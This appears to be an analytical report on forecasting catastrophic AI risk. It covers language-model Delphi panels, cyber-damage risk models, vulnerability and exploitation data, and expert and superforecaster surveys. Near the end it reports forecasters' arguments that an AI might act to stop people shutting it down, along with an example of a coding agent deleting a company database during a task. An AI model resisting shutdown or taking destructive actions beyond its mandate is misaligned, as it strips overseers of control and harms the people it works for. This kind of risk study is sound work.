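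The people who answer may differ from those who don't. Hemming and colleagues invited 305 people, of whom 76 completed the first round and 58 the second. When asked to recommend experts, participants named 85 men and 37 women. In surveys about AI, researchers' views about the risk could affect whether they reply. Suppose 10% of researchers are very worried, and 40% of them reply but only 10% of the others do. The very worried would then make up 31% of respondents. The bias could equally run the other way, if worried researchers were too busy to reply or their employers discouraged it. In a Delphi study, panellists with unusual views may also drop out between rounds, which would make the group seem to have converged even if nobody had changed their mind.

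Soares and colleagues describe a bias in which experts with a personal stake in the outcome favour evidence for what they already believe or hope. Many AI experts work for companies that sell AI or for groups that campaign against it, and rewording the questions cannot remove that stake.

### Can language models replace the panel?

Lorenz and Fritz propose running Delphi with language models in every role. They first released the method in February 2026. They give five copies of a model different personas, such as a malware analyst and a former intelligence officer, and each makes an estimate and explains it. Another copy, acting as mediator, summarises the answers, and the five then revise their estimates. Using GPT-5.1 to repeat one human study of ransomware took about 11 minutes and cost $11.

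Lorenz and Fritz tested the panels on questions with known answers. For three hacking benchmarks, they hid one AI agent's score and asked a panel to estimate it from the other agents' scores. Panels of GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were wrong by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, whereas guessing the mean of the other scores was wrong by 12 to 20 points. The estimates became far less accurate when the researchers hid the names of the agents and the benchmark, as expected if the panels were using the names.

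The AI panels also came fairly close to human experts on many questions. When Malcolm Murray and others asked two human panels how likely criminals with AI help were to develop working malware, the panels differed from each other by 16.6 points on average. GPT-5.1 differed from one of them by 5.0. The AI and human panels agreed less on open-ended numbers. When told to start from ten groups of attackers and imagine a very capable AI, the human panel gave a median of 30 groups, GPT-5.1 gave 27 and Opus 4.1 gave 175.

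Unclear wording and conformity together distorted the personas' answers to a question about ransom payments. The question mentioned both an average payment of $550,000 and a 30% chance that a victim pays. The researchers wanted the size of a payment when a victim does pay, and the human experts answered accordingly. But four of the five personas in each panel started from the product of the two figures, $165,000. In the Opus panel, the one persona that had understood the question cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000 after seeing that it was an outlier. After the researchers reworded the question, every persona started within 6% of $550,000. Rerunning a human panel to find such a mistake would have taken months.

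The five personas should not be counted as five independent experts. In the first round of the ransomware study, estimates differed by 2.4 points between personas on the same model and by 4.8 points between models given the same persona. After the mediator's summary, the gap between personas was 0.5 points. Lorenz and Fritz therefore recommend judging uncertainty from the first round and from disagreement between models. Reporting only the final spread would greatly overstate how much is known.

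A deeper objection is that the panels may repeat published opinion. Lorenz and Fritz tested the simplest form of this by asking the models to recall benchmark scores with no other information. The errors from recall were about three to four times as large as the panels', so the panels were not just reciting scores. The two human studies of hacking also came out after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have copied those experts' answers.

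A model can absorb a field's general opinions without memorising any particular answer. Most of the improvement on the benchmarks came from revealing the agents' names, which let the models use what they had already read about those agents. This helps in predicting benchmark scores, because the agents' published reputations are largely correct and someone can check them. On AI extinction, the models will have read Carlsmith's 5% estimate, the surveys and the arguments about both, but no one can check whether any of it is right. If a panel of models agreed with human experts about extinction, that would add little evidence, because the models might be repeating the experts' own views.

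## How are test results turned into estimates of damage?

Benchmark scores measure the share of tasks an AI solves, so researchers use risk models to estimate damage in money or deaths. They break a path to harm into quantities that experts can estimate separately, then combine the estimates. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* treats capability scores as inputs to such a model, not as its output. This modeling is most developed for cyberattacks, because criminals already use AI and past attacks provide some data.

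### From a benchmark score to a sum of money

Murray and colleagues start by choosing a scenario, which specifies the attacker, the target and the kind of attack. Combining standard lists of each gives 560 possible scenarios. They drop unrealistic ones, such as amateurs attacking well-guarded defence systems, and favour those that have been common. They settled on nine scenarios for *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, ranging from amateurs sending fraudulent emails to state agencies stealing secrets.

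They then set a baseline, the expected yearly damage if AI gave attackers no useful help. To calculate it, they multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. The figures come mostly from records that predate criminals' widespread use of AI, and a specialist reviews each one. To test this review, the researchers secretly falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent to one specialist, who objected to all three. But nobody has good data on how often attacks succeed, because attackers rarely reveal their failures and victims often hide breaches.

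Next, the researchers attach an indicator to each quantity. They use two benchmarks: Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, in which an AI must find, exploit or repair 40 real software flaws. Uplift trials would be more direct evidence, but they are expensive and each one covers only the AI systems tested. The benchmarks match the scenarios imperfectly. For example, neither tests how well an AI can deceive people, which is central to email fraud.

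Experts then estimate how much AI would change each quantity. They suppose that a given task is the hardest an AI can reliably solve, and that attackers have unrestricted access to that AI. They repeat this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, which gives a curve that also covers AI systems nobody has built yet. The experts follow the IDEA protocol, described in the last section. One scenario can require 50 estimates from each person and up to a month of part-time work.

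The researchers recombine the answers using a method called Monte Carlo simulation. They turn each expert's range into a probability distribution. A computer then draws one value for every quantity, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times to produce a distribution of possible yearly losses. Each draw uses only one expert's answers, so if an expert is pessimistic about every quantity, those pessimistic answers are multiplied together rather than mixed with other experts' answers.

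### Small changes multiply, and so do errors

An invented example shows how the arithmetic works:

| | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 120 | × 1.2 |
| Attempts each per year | 2 | 3 | × 1.5 |
| Chance of success | 5% | 8% | × 1.6 |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $1.2 million | × 1.2 |
| Expected damage per year | $10 million | $34.6 million | × 3.46 |

The expected damage more than triples, although no other quantity rises by more than 60%. The rise in the chance of success can come from even smaller changes, because the researchers divide an attack into as many as 14 stages and multiply their probabilities. If an attack has ten stages and each has a 74% chance of success, the whole attack succeeds 4.9% of the time. Raising each stage to 78% gives 8.3%. An improvement of four percentage points per stage, which might be hard to notice in a test, is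 therefore enough to produce the change in the chance of success shown in the table.

Errors multiply in the same way. Suppose each of the four estimates with AI could be up to 1.5 times too high or too low. If all four err in the same direction, the true figure could be as low as $6.8 million, which would mean AI had reduced the damage, or as high as $175 million. Independent errors would partly cancel, giving a typical range of about $15 million to $78 million. Experts' errors are probably not independent, since someone who overestimates AI's effect on one quantity is likely to overestimate its effect on the others.

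A higher success rate would probably attract more attackers. Murray and colleagues leave out this effect, which could make their estimates too low.

### What the panels expected

In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried out the estimation step in a two-hour workshop. They asked specialists how likely a criminal group was to create and deploy working malware (harmful software) against a large company, given that the group had completed the earlier steps of the attack. Seven of the 20 specialists invited answered every question, and the researchers excluded two who had misread this one. The panel thought the AI systems of the time raised the probability from a baseline of 25% to 30–35%, and that an AI able to solve the hardest puzzles would raise it to 40–65%.

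The researchers had divided the panel into two groups, and the wide upper range reflects a disagreement between them. One group thought that many criminals have limited skills, so an AI that could solve hard puzzles would help them greatly. The other thought that puzzles are isolated problems, while real malware involves many connected ones. For the second-hardest task, the final estimates averaged 58% in the first group and 33% in the second. If nothing else changed, the invented $10 million baseline would rise to about $23 million using the first group's average and $13 million using the second's.

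Better scores on the same kind of puzzle would not settle this, because the groups disagreed about what the puzzles show. So the researchers recommend tests closer to real attacks, including uplift trials. The workshop may also have encouraged rising estimates, because participants saw the tasks in order of difficulty and some felt pushed to give a higher figure each time.

The larger study had more time but few more people. The researchers approached 43 specialists, and nine took part. All nine gave estimates for the same scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, in which criminals lock or steal data and demand payment. The estimates for the other eight scenarios came from language models assigned five expert personas, and a specialist checked for implausible answers.

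In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of autumn 2025 raised the expected damage, with the largest relative increase for amateur email fraud. The estimates were higher still for AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks. No single quantity consistently contributed most to the increase, and the number of attempts per attacker never did. The AI personas' rationale was that more attempts would draw more police attention and require more infrastructure.

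In the ransomware scenario, where the researchers could compare human experts with AI personas, the experts predicted much larger increases in damage, sometimes more than ten times as large. The two groups gave similar probabilities, but the personas' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The results for the other eight scenarios may therefore be too low. The human answers had problems too. One expert's figure for attackers with AI was a third of the baseline without it, apparently because the expert overlooked the baseline.

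Expected damage fell in two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The personas argued that current AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or get in their way. But part of the fall came from the shape of the personas' ranges. To get an average from a range, the researchers use

(lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) ÷ 6

A narrower range can make attacks look less damaging on average, even when the best guess rises. Suppose the baseline damage per attack has a best guess of $1 million and a range from $0.5 million to $10 million, which gives an average of $2.4 million. If a persona then gives a best guess of $1.2 million for attackers with AI, but a range of only $0.8 million to $2 million, the average is $1.3 million. The average has fallen by nearly half even though the best guess has risen by a fifth.

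The researchers advise against basing decisions on their exact figures. Comparing the two kinds of estimator supports that caution, because changing who answers the questions can change the estimates more than moving from one generation of AI to the next.

### When the benchmark runs out

A benchmark can show differences between the best AI systems only while they still fail some of its tasks. When the researchers ran their simulations in October 2025, the best AI solved 55% of the tasks in Cybench. About six months later, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, which had essentially reached the maximum score, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The quantities in the risk models that depend on Cybench would therefore be about the same for this system as for a much better one.

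Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks into an index, most of which test whether an AI can turn a known flaw into a working attack. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Detecting this lead required newer tests that were hard enough to separate the strongest models, because on some older ones Mythos Preview looked little better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

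The evidence on finding unknown flaws is less clear. A group of 21 organisations recorded 142% more serious flaws in April than the 2025 level, and 262% more in May. The increase coincided with Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic offered partners up to $100 million of free AI use to search for flaws in important software. Some of the increase may therefore come from people searching harder, and older AI systems might have found many of the same flaws. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a code library that developers had already checked with several AI tools.

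A seven-month lead on such an index can't be converted directly into an estimate of damage, because writing working attack code covers only some of the stages in a risk model and most tests have no defenders. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. Epoch AI reports that Mythos Preview completed one of the institute's practice networks in three of ten attempts, which no other system had done. But the journalist Tom Quinn reports that the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

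### More known flaws, but how many more attacks?

Murray and colleagues suggest checking their method against real losses. If a risk model predicts ten times as much damage but losses barely change, its estimates need review. Data on software flaws offer a partial check for 2026, because they count flaws and attacks rather than losses.

Researchers had recorded more than 100,000 new software flaws in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025 (Loupia, *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*, 2026). The security company VulnCheck believes that researchers found most of them with help from AI. But VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) counted only 495 flaws with first evidence of exploitation by attackers in the first half of the year, or 1.4% of the number published, down from 1.9% a year earlier.

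The share of published flaws that were exploited fell partly because the number of published flaws grew faster than the number exploited. Compared with the previous six months, published flaws rose by 45% and exploited flaws by 10%, according to The Next Web. Damage depends on the attacks, which can increase even as the share falls.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) is less reassuring. It finds that AI is changing the pace of exploitation as well as discovery. According to Greig (2026), in *Google*, the group counted 141 flaws that were both disclosed and exploited between January and August, against 127 in all of 2025. The monthly rate was therefore about two-thirds higher. Google and VulnCheck count different things, so their totals aren't comparable, but both found an increase.

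VulnCheck also looked at 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI and saw evidence that attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%. Its researcher Patrick Garrity called AI-assisted discovery "overhyped relative to the evidence available today". The low rate is good evidence that publishing AI-found flaws has not yet caused a wave of attacks. It is weaker evidence about what criminals do with AI, because a criminal who finds a flaw has no reason to report it or credit the tool.

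Criminals may also gain more from AI after a flaw has been discovered. Google's analysts think attackers may be using it more to exploit published flaws than to find new ones. In one case, a security company's autonomous AI agent found a serious flaw. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of its publication, and five more groups were doing so within a week.

These figures fit a moderate rise in attacks better than a tenfold one, but they do not show how much of the rise AI caused. Murray and colleagues point out that AI capabilities and attack patterns are changing together, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. The data are also of little use for estimating the chance of one exceptionally damaging attack, because they count each exploited flaw once, whether it affects ten computers or ten million.

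### Can defenders use the same tools?

The nine risk models leave out how defenders would respond to AI, partly because the researchers expect attackers to adopt it faster. Including that response could change the estimates a great deal. Suppose that, in the invented example, defenders' own AI cut the success rate from 8% to 4% and better recovery cut the damage per success from $1.2 million to $0.8 million. With the same 360 attempts a year, the expected damage would be $11.5 million, close to the level before anyone had AI.

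AI has helped defenders a lot in finding security flaws. Epoch AI reports that Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said AI did a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. But finding a flaw doesn't protect users until someone fixes it and they install the fix.

Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that only 217 flaws had been fixed after the project's first seven months. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares this with 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public ledger, 7,349 of which Anthropic had made public. Since September the ledger had gained nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes. Checking reports also takes up software maintainers' time. The curl project, for example, rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

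The ledger probably makes defenders look slower than they are. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that it covers only open-source software. Companies such as Microsoft and Cisco also use the model on their own products, and the ledger omits the flaws they quietly fix. It therefore shows a serious backlog among open-source projects, which often supply code for many other programs, but it cannot show how well defenders are doing overall.

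AI can write repairs too, though not yet reliably. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious and complicated flaws. Both had low success rates, often closing only some of the routes an attacker could use or changing how the program behaved. The researchers chose hard cases, so the result is weaker evidence about routine repairs, and newer systems have come out since. It does suggest that skilled engineers will remain a bottleneck for the flaws that matter most. In October 2026 Anthropic widened defenders' access to its flaw-finding systems, but experts quoted in Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* still saw repair as the main constraint.

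Whether attackers or defenders benefit then depends on how quickly each acts. If attackers can exploit a published flaw after four days and a company installs the repair after 30, the company is exposed for 26 days. Installing it after ten days would cut the exposure to six. An AI that finds flaws faster than people can repair them may help attackers on balance, even if only defenders can use it, because attackers learn where to look when a flaw is published.

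### What separates costly crime from catastrophe?

Cybercrime already costs the world hundreds of billions of dollars a year, according to an estimate quoted in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. That is more than the lowest threshold for a catastrophe, $100 billion, but the threshold applies to a single event, and the yearly total is spread over a huge number of separate crimes. If each successful attack cost $1.2 million, as in the invented example, one event would have to include about 83,000 of them to reach the threshold.

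More of the same crime is therefore unlikely to cause a catastrophe. An attacker would have to harm a great many victims at once, perhaps through software they all use, or disable physical systems such as power and water for long enough that people died. Most criminals have little reason to attempt this, because they make money from victims who can still pay. A hostile state or a group that wanted destruction might have a reason, so which attackers matter depends on the size of the harm.

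Expected damage doesn't distinguish many small harms from a small chance of a very large one. An expected loss of $10 billion a year could come from 10,000 crimes that cost $1 million each, or from a 10% yearly chance of one event that costs $100 billion. Only the second involves a catastrophe, though an insurer might treat the two alike.

Researchers can also easily miss rare disasters when they set the baseline. Suppose one attack in 1,000 causes $100 billion of damage and the rest cause $1 million each. The true average is about $101 million per attack. A researcher with records of 300 attacks would have a 74% chance of seeing no disaster, and would then estimate the average at $1 million, about 100 times too low. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates such risks, because experts give ranges for the average damage and not for the worst case. They recommend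 modelling extreme events separately.

Two of the nine scenarios involve attacks on critical infrastructure. For large facilities, the AI personas consistently answered that 2025 systems could not give meaningful help with the sophisticated parts of an attack, but that a system able to solve every benchmark task probably could. These answers are a reason to watch newer systems closely, but they don't estimate deaths, because the researchers measured all harm in dollars.

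Attacks with no precedent are also harder to estimate. If the baseline number of attackers is zero, multiplying it by any uplift still gives zero, so experts have to supply an absolute figure with no record to start from. Loss of control has no baseline without AI because it can't happen without AI. The method was designed for variations on familiar crimes, and the researchers chose scenarios partly because they had happened before.

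Such a selection could miss, for example, an AI finding a mathematical weakness in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Many organisations can depend on the same cryptography, so the weakness could expose them all at once, unlike a flaw in one company's software. The damage would depend on whether organisations replaced the cryptography before an attacker could use the weakness, which no benchmark score measures.

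*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* examines five industries, including nuclear power and aviation. All five combine estimates of overall risk with firm guarantees against unacceptable events, rather than relying on expected damage alone for their worst cases. Engineers can often give such guarantees for machines built from parts whose behaviour they understand well. AI developers train their systems on data instead of designing each part, and they cannot yet explain the resulting systems well enough to give the same guarantees.

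## What probabilities have experts given, and why do they differ?

Published probabilities of a disaster caused by AI range from one in a million to 70%. Both figures are medians from groups of superforecasters that the same institute surveyed four years apart. They don't contradict each other, because the first is for human extinction by 2030 and the second is for an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Most of the apparent disagreement between surveys shrinks once a reader checks who answered, when, what the question was and how the researchers combined the answers.

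The most recent figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which questioned its standing panel between 19 May and 10 June 2026. Saeri and colleagues ran their Delphi study of 272 AI risk specialists from September to November 2025. The institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) gives forecasts by biologists and biosecurity specialists. The oldest figures in the table are from the institute's 2022 tournament, as Hadshar reports them.

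| Study | Outcome | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 panel | One AI-driven event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | By 2050 | Experts 62%, superforecasters 70% (medians) |
| Same panel | AI-related catastrophe in which over 10% of humanity dies within five years | By 2100 | Experts 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid (medians) |
| Saeri and colleagues | Catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities: over a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable intangible harm | By September 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |
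| Forecasting Research Institute, biological risk | Human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths | In 2028 | 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI has certain abilities (medians) |
| Hadshar, 2022 tournament | AI catastrophe in which over 10% of humanity dies within five years | By 2100 | AI experts 12%, superforecasters 2.13% (medians) |
| Same tournament | AI reduces humanity to fewer than 5,000 people | By 2100 | AI experts 3%, superforecasters 0.38% (medians) |

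### What the 2026 panel expects

Members of the public gave the smaller event a median of 35%, about half the experts' figure. But the experts were more hopeful about AI in general. In the previous round of questions, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 57.5% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public. The experts' two views are compatible, because a country can suffer an accident that kills 50 people and still gain a great deal from the technology behind it.

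The median expert put the probability of the larger catastrophe at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if AI progress is slow, and at 1%, 5% and 10% if it is rapid.

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about catastrophes of that size from any cause. With rapid progress, the median was 15% by 2100, and the median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI, which leaves about 5% for other causes. With slow progress, AI's share was roughly 30%. If AI's 2% is 30% of the total, the total is about 6.7%, which leaves 4.7% for other causes. This arithmetic is rough because medians don't subtract exactly, but the experts seem to see AI as an added danger that leaves the risk from nuclear war, pandemics and other causes about the same.

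Experts who attributed a larger share of catastrophic risk to AI argued that it is becoming so involved in every path to catastrophe that a disaster without it is hard to imagine. If that is right, AI's share could rise without any increase in danger. For example, someone who starts a war in 2080 will probably have used AI to plan it, whether or not AI made the war more likely.

The panel expects faster AI progress to raise losses from ordinary cybercrime proportionally less than the risk of catastrophe. The FBI received reports of nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025. The median expert expects $46 billion in 2031 if progress is slow and about half more, $70 billion, if it is rapid. The panel expects rapid progress to multiply the risk of the catastrophe by five. The experts also gave a one-in-four chance that crime losses would reach at least $93 billion in 2031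 if progress is rapid.

### Twenty-four risks in five years

Saeri and colleagues asked about 24 separate risks, from toxic content to AI systems that pursue their own goals. For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk. They gave 18 of the 24 risks a mean probability of at least 10% of causing catastrophic harm within five years, assuming that companies and governments took no further precautions.

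| Risk | No further precautions | With pragmatic precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Even with precautions, no risk fell below 5%.

Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported the result as a 20% chance that AI would either acquire dangerous weapons capabilities or do harm on a scale that might kill millions of people. But the top category also included other harms, so an expert who expected $100 billion of losses and no deaths, or a worldwide loss of privacy, would also have put points in it.

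The 24 figures also can't be added together. If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. If the risks instead tended to occur together, the chance could be as low as 21.5%, the highest figure for any single risk. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for this combined probability, and they warn that the outcomes are probably correlated.

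### Why does one panel give 16% and the other 21.5%?

The median expert on the institute's 2026 panel also gave a 25% chance that the smaller event, if it ever happened, would happen by 2031. Multiplying 62% by 25% gives about a 16% chance that it happens by then.

The Delphi panel's 21.5% is higher than the other panel's estimate, even though it has an earlier deadline, covers only one of 24 risks and requires a million deaths rather than 50. Any single event that kills a million people also kills at least 50, so nobody could consistently think the deadlier outcome was more likely. Either the two panels were answering different questions or they hold very different beliefs.

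One difference is that 21.5% is a mean, which a worried minority can pull up. Suppose 20 out of 100 raters answer 80% and the other 80 answer 7%. The mean is 21.6%, but the median is 7%. Something like this probably happened, because Saeri and colleagues report that their experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe. Anyone could calculate the medians from the study's published data. The 16% is also flawed because it is a product of medians.

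The questions also differ in what they count. The institute asked about a single event. The Delphi study's question, as published by MIT FutureTech, the research group behind it, asks how likely each level of harm is "to occur from" a risk over five years. Under that wording, many small losses can add up to a catastrophe, and written comments show that some experts read it this way. One treated $20 billion a year, a fifth of the threshold, as catastrophic and wrote that cyberattacks involving AI already cost far more. Another wrote the same about scams.

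The institute's cybercrime forecasts show how easily this reading meets the threshold. The slow-progress figures add up to about $170 billion between 2026 and 2030, if the missing years are filled in evenly. An expert who attributed three-fifths of that to AI would reach $100 billion from crimes reported to one country's police, without any event that most people would call a catastrophe.

The scale also counted intangible harms. Experts had to use whichever of its ten kinds of harm reached the highest level, and the top level included authoritarian lock-in and a total surveillance state. The 2026 panel could count these only if people died or lost money on a large scale. This difference probably explains much of the 18% for centralisation of power, but less of the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities.

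The Delphi panel was also told to assume that nobody would take extra precautions, while the 2026 panel could allow for them. The 2026 panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. If the Delphi experts had given pragmatic precautions a 50% chance, their overall figure for dangerous capabilities would have been halfway between 21.5% and 12%, or about 17%. That would nearly close the gap between the two panels, but it doesn't explain the difference in the number of deaths.

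The answer categories are a weaker explanation. People tend to spread probability evenly across the answers they are given (see the section on expert judgements). With five levels, this moves estimates towards 20% for each, which may partly explain why no risk fell below 5%, even exposure to toxic content. But when a question has only two answers, such as whether an event will happen by 2050, it moves estimates towards 50%, so the 2026 panel's figure could be too high for the same reason.

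Finally, the participants differed. The 2026 panel includes economists and other experts who don't work on AI risk, while Saeri and colleagues recruited people who do, partly through a public form on which anyone could nominate themselves. They asked each participant only about their own specialties. One in five of the people they invited directly or through colleagues completed the survey. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their participants may be more worried than AI experts in general.

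No one can say how much each difference contributed without asking the same people both questions. The mean, the five-year total and the assumption about precautions could each account for most of the six-point gap. The difference in deaths is much larger, most plausibly because many Delphi experts were not thinking about a million deaths at all. The 21.5% is therefore reasonable evidence that specialists expect very costly harm from AI soon, but poor evidence about the chance of mass death.

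### How much would particular AI abilities add?

For its study of biological risk, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. It also asked how that chance would change if AI reached various levels of ability.

The experts' median baseline estimate was 0.3% a year. It rose to 1.5% assuming AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments. If these yearly risks stayed constant, the total risk over a decade would be about 3% at the baseline and 14% with such AI. Superforecasters gave similar answers, although they are usually much less worried about AI than experts are.

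Most participants thought AI would not reach that score until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already reached it by April 2025. Nobody asked the experts again after that, so 1.5% may not be their current estimate of the risk. When they gave that figure, they may have assumed that an AI with that score would also be very useful to people in a laboratory. The later trial with novices, described in the section on biological attacks, found at most a modest benefit from AI of that generation. An expert who knew about both o3's score and the trial might reasonably settle on a figure between 0.3% and 1.5%, although newer models are more capable.

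Researchers also asked about a more direct assumption, that AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make a living virus. The median estimate was then 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies made their safeguards hard to bypass and the law required sellers of synthetic genetic material to check their customers and orders. These measures would remove about nine-tenths of the risk that AI had added (0.85 of 0.95 percentage points).

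### The older surveys

In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median probability of a catastrophe by 2050 was 5%. Only 30 of them answered that question, so the median is less reliable than the total of 169 participants suggests. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a figure of 2% from the 2026 panel's experts. The lower figure doesn't show that experts have become less worried, because the later panel includes economists and people from industry as well as AI researchers. To measure whether experts changed their minds, the institute would have to question the same people twice.

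AI Impacts ran the largest survey of researchers in late 2023, with 2,778 respondents who had published at leading AI conferences. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, was 5%. The survey asked other respondents, chosen at random, how likely the same outcome was to result from people's inability to control AI, and their median was 10%. An outcome can't be more likely to happen through one cause than through all its possible causes combined, so the wording alone seems to have doubled the answer.

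More recent surveys don't always ask for probabilities. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in one new survey favour slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. People can hold that view with very different estimates of the risk. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was almost twice as likely as one caused by AI, at 4% against 2.13%. But when asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent catastrophes, they gave the largest share to AI, perhaps because they thought work on AI risk was underfunded.

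### Disagreement about how fast AI will improve

Forecasters may give a low probability because they think catastrophe would be hard to bring about, don't expect powerful AI soon, doubt that anyone or anything would try to cause one, or trust people to stop it. Their written reasons partly show which of these beliefs they hold.

In 2022, teams that gave low estimates wrote that AI might need new breakthroughs and that past predictions of advanced AI had been poor. Teams that gave high estimates noted that recent progress had been faster than forecasters expected. In 2026, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk, because it leaves less time for laws and society to adapt.

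It would be useful to know how likely the 2026 panel thinks the rapid scenario is. The institute asked about this in an earlier round, but it did so by asking the panel to predict its own later verdict. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that the answers are therefore not plain probabilities of rapid progress, and the institute has since corrected its description of them.

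The catastrophe forecasts allow a rough estimate instead. Experts gave 2% by 2050 overall, 1% in the slow world and 5% in the rapid one. If those were the only two possibilities, and w were the chance of rapid progress, then

1% × (1 − w) + 5% × w = 2%

which gives w = 25%. The 2030 figures give 24%. The experts' real figure is probably lower, because progress could also fall somewhere in between. In the round before, the same panel gave an 80% chance that most of its members would agree AGI exists before 2100 and, if so, a one-in-four chance that this would happen by 2039. Together these imply about a 20% chance by 2039, and the rapid scenario requires more than AGI and has a deadline nine years earlier.

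The panel may have underestimated how fast AI will progress. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that superforecasters underestimated AI progress the most over the previous 18 months, and that experts came closer but also underestimated it. A reader who accepts this has reason to move towards the panel's rapid-progress figures, even if they think the panel is right about everything else.

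However, beliefs about progress explain little of the gap between experts and superforecasters. Among the people who answered a follow-up survey after the 2022 tournament, the experts' median for AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 2%, about nine times the superforecasters' 0.225%. When both groups assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070, the experts' median was still six times as high, at 6% compared with 1%. With the deadline moved to 2200, the medians were 7% and 3%. Much of the remaining disagreement may be about how long a catastrophe would take, which depends on how hard it is to cause and how well people resist. The comparison is loose because the follow-up asked about extinction from any cause, while the first pair of figures covers only extinction caused by AI.

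### Disagreement about whether it could be done

Sceptics in the tournament, like RAND's team, stressed that people in remote places would be hard to reach, and added that an AI would have little reason to make the effort. Others replied that there are many possible methods, including technologies nobody has invented yet, and that an AI might need to succeed only once.

These arguments mostly concern extinction, but the forecasts suggest that the two groups disagree more about lesser catastrophes. Dividing each group's probability of extinction by its probability of a catastrophe gives the chance that a catastrophe, once it happened, would go on to kill nearly everyone:

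| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 6% | 22% | 25% |
| Superforecasters | 1% | 4% | 18% |

The groups' estimates for 2100 are fairly close, at 25% and 18%. They disagree mainly about whether AI will kill a tenth of humanity in the first place, which the experts consider nearly six times as likely. Both rows also rise over time, which is consistent with forecasters expecting later AI systems to be better able to overcome obstacles.

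The superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 4% and of extinction from one at 0.074%, a ratio of about 2%. They therefore thought an AI catastrophe was almost ten times as likely as a nuclear one to end in extinction. This fits RAND's finding that nuclear weapons would leave survivors, but it also means that even these sceptical forecasters did not think human resilience protects equally against every threat. These ratios compare medians, so they are only a rough guide to what any individual forecaster believes.

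### Disagreement about motive

Some tournament teams argued that AI systems would have no ill intent, or would look for resources in space rather than on Earth. Others answered that an AI might act first to stop people from shutting it down, or might use up resources people need to survive.

The Delphi experts had a similar dispute. Some thought AI has no goals of its own and that any harm comes from the people who build and use it. Another replied with the example of a coding agent that deletes a company's database while trying to complete a task. Such an agent does something its users do not want, whatever one calls its state of mind, and the same mistake in an airline passenger database would cause chaos. This reply holds for accidents, but a catastrophe that requires years of concealment needs an AI with something much closer to a lasting goal.

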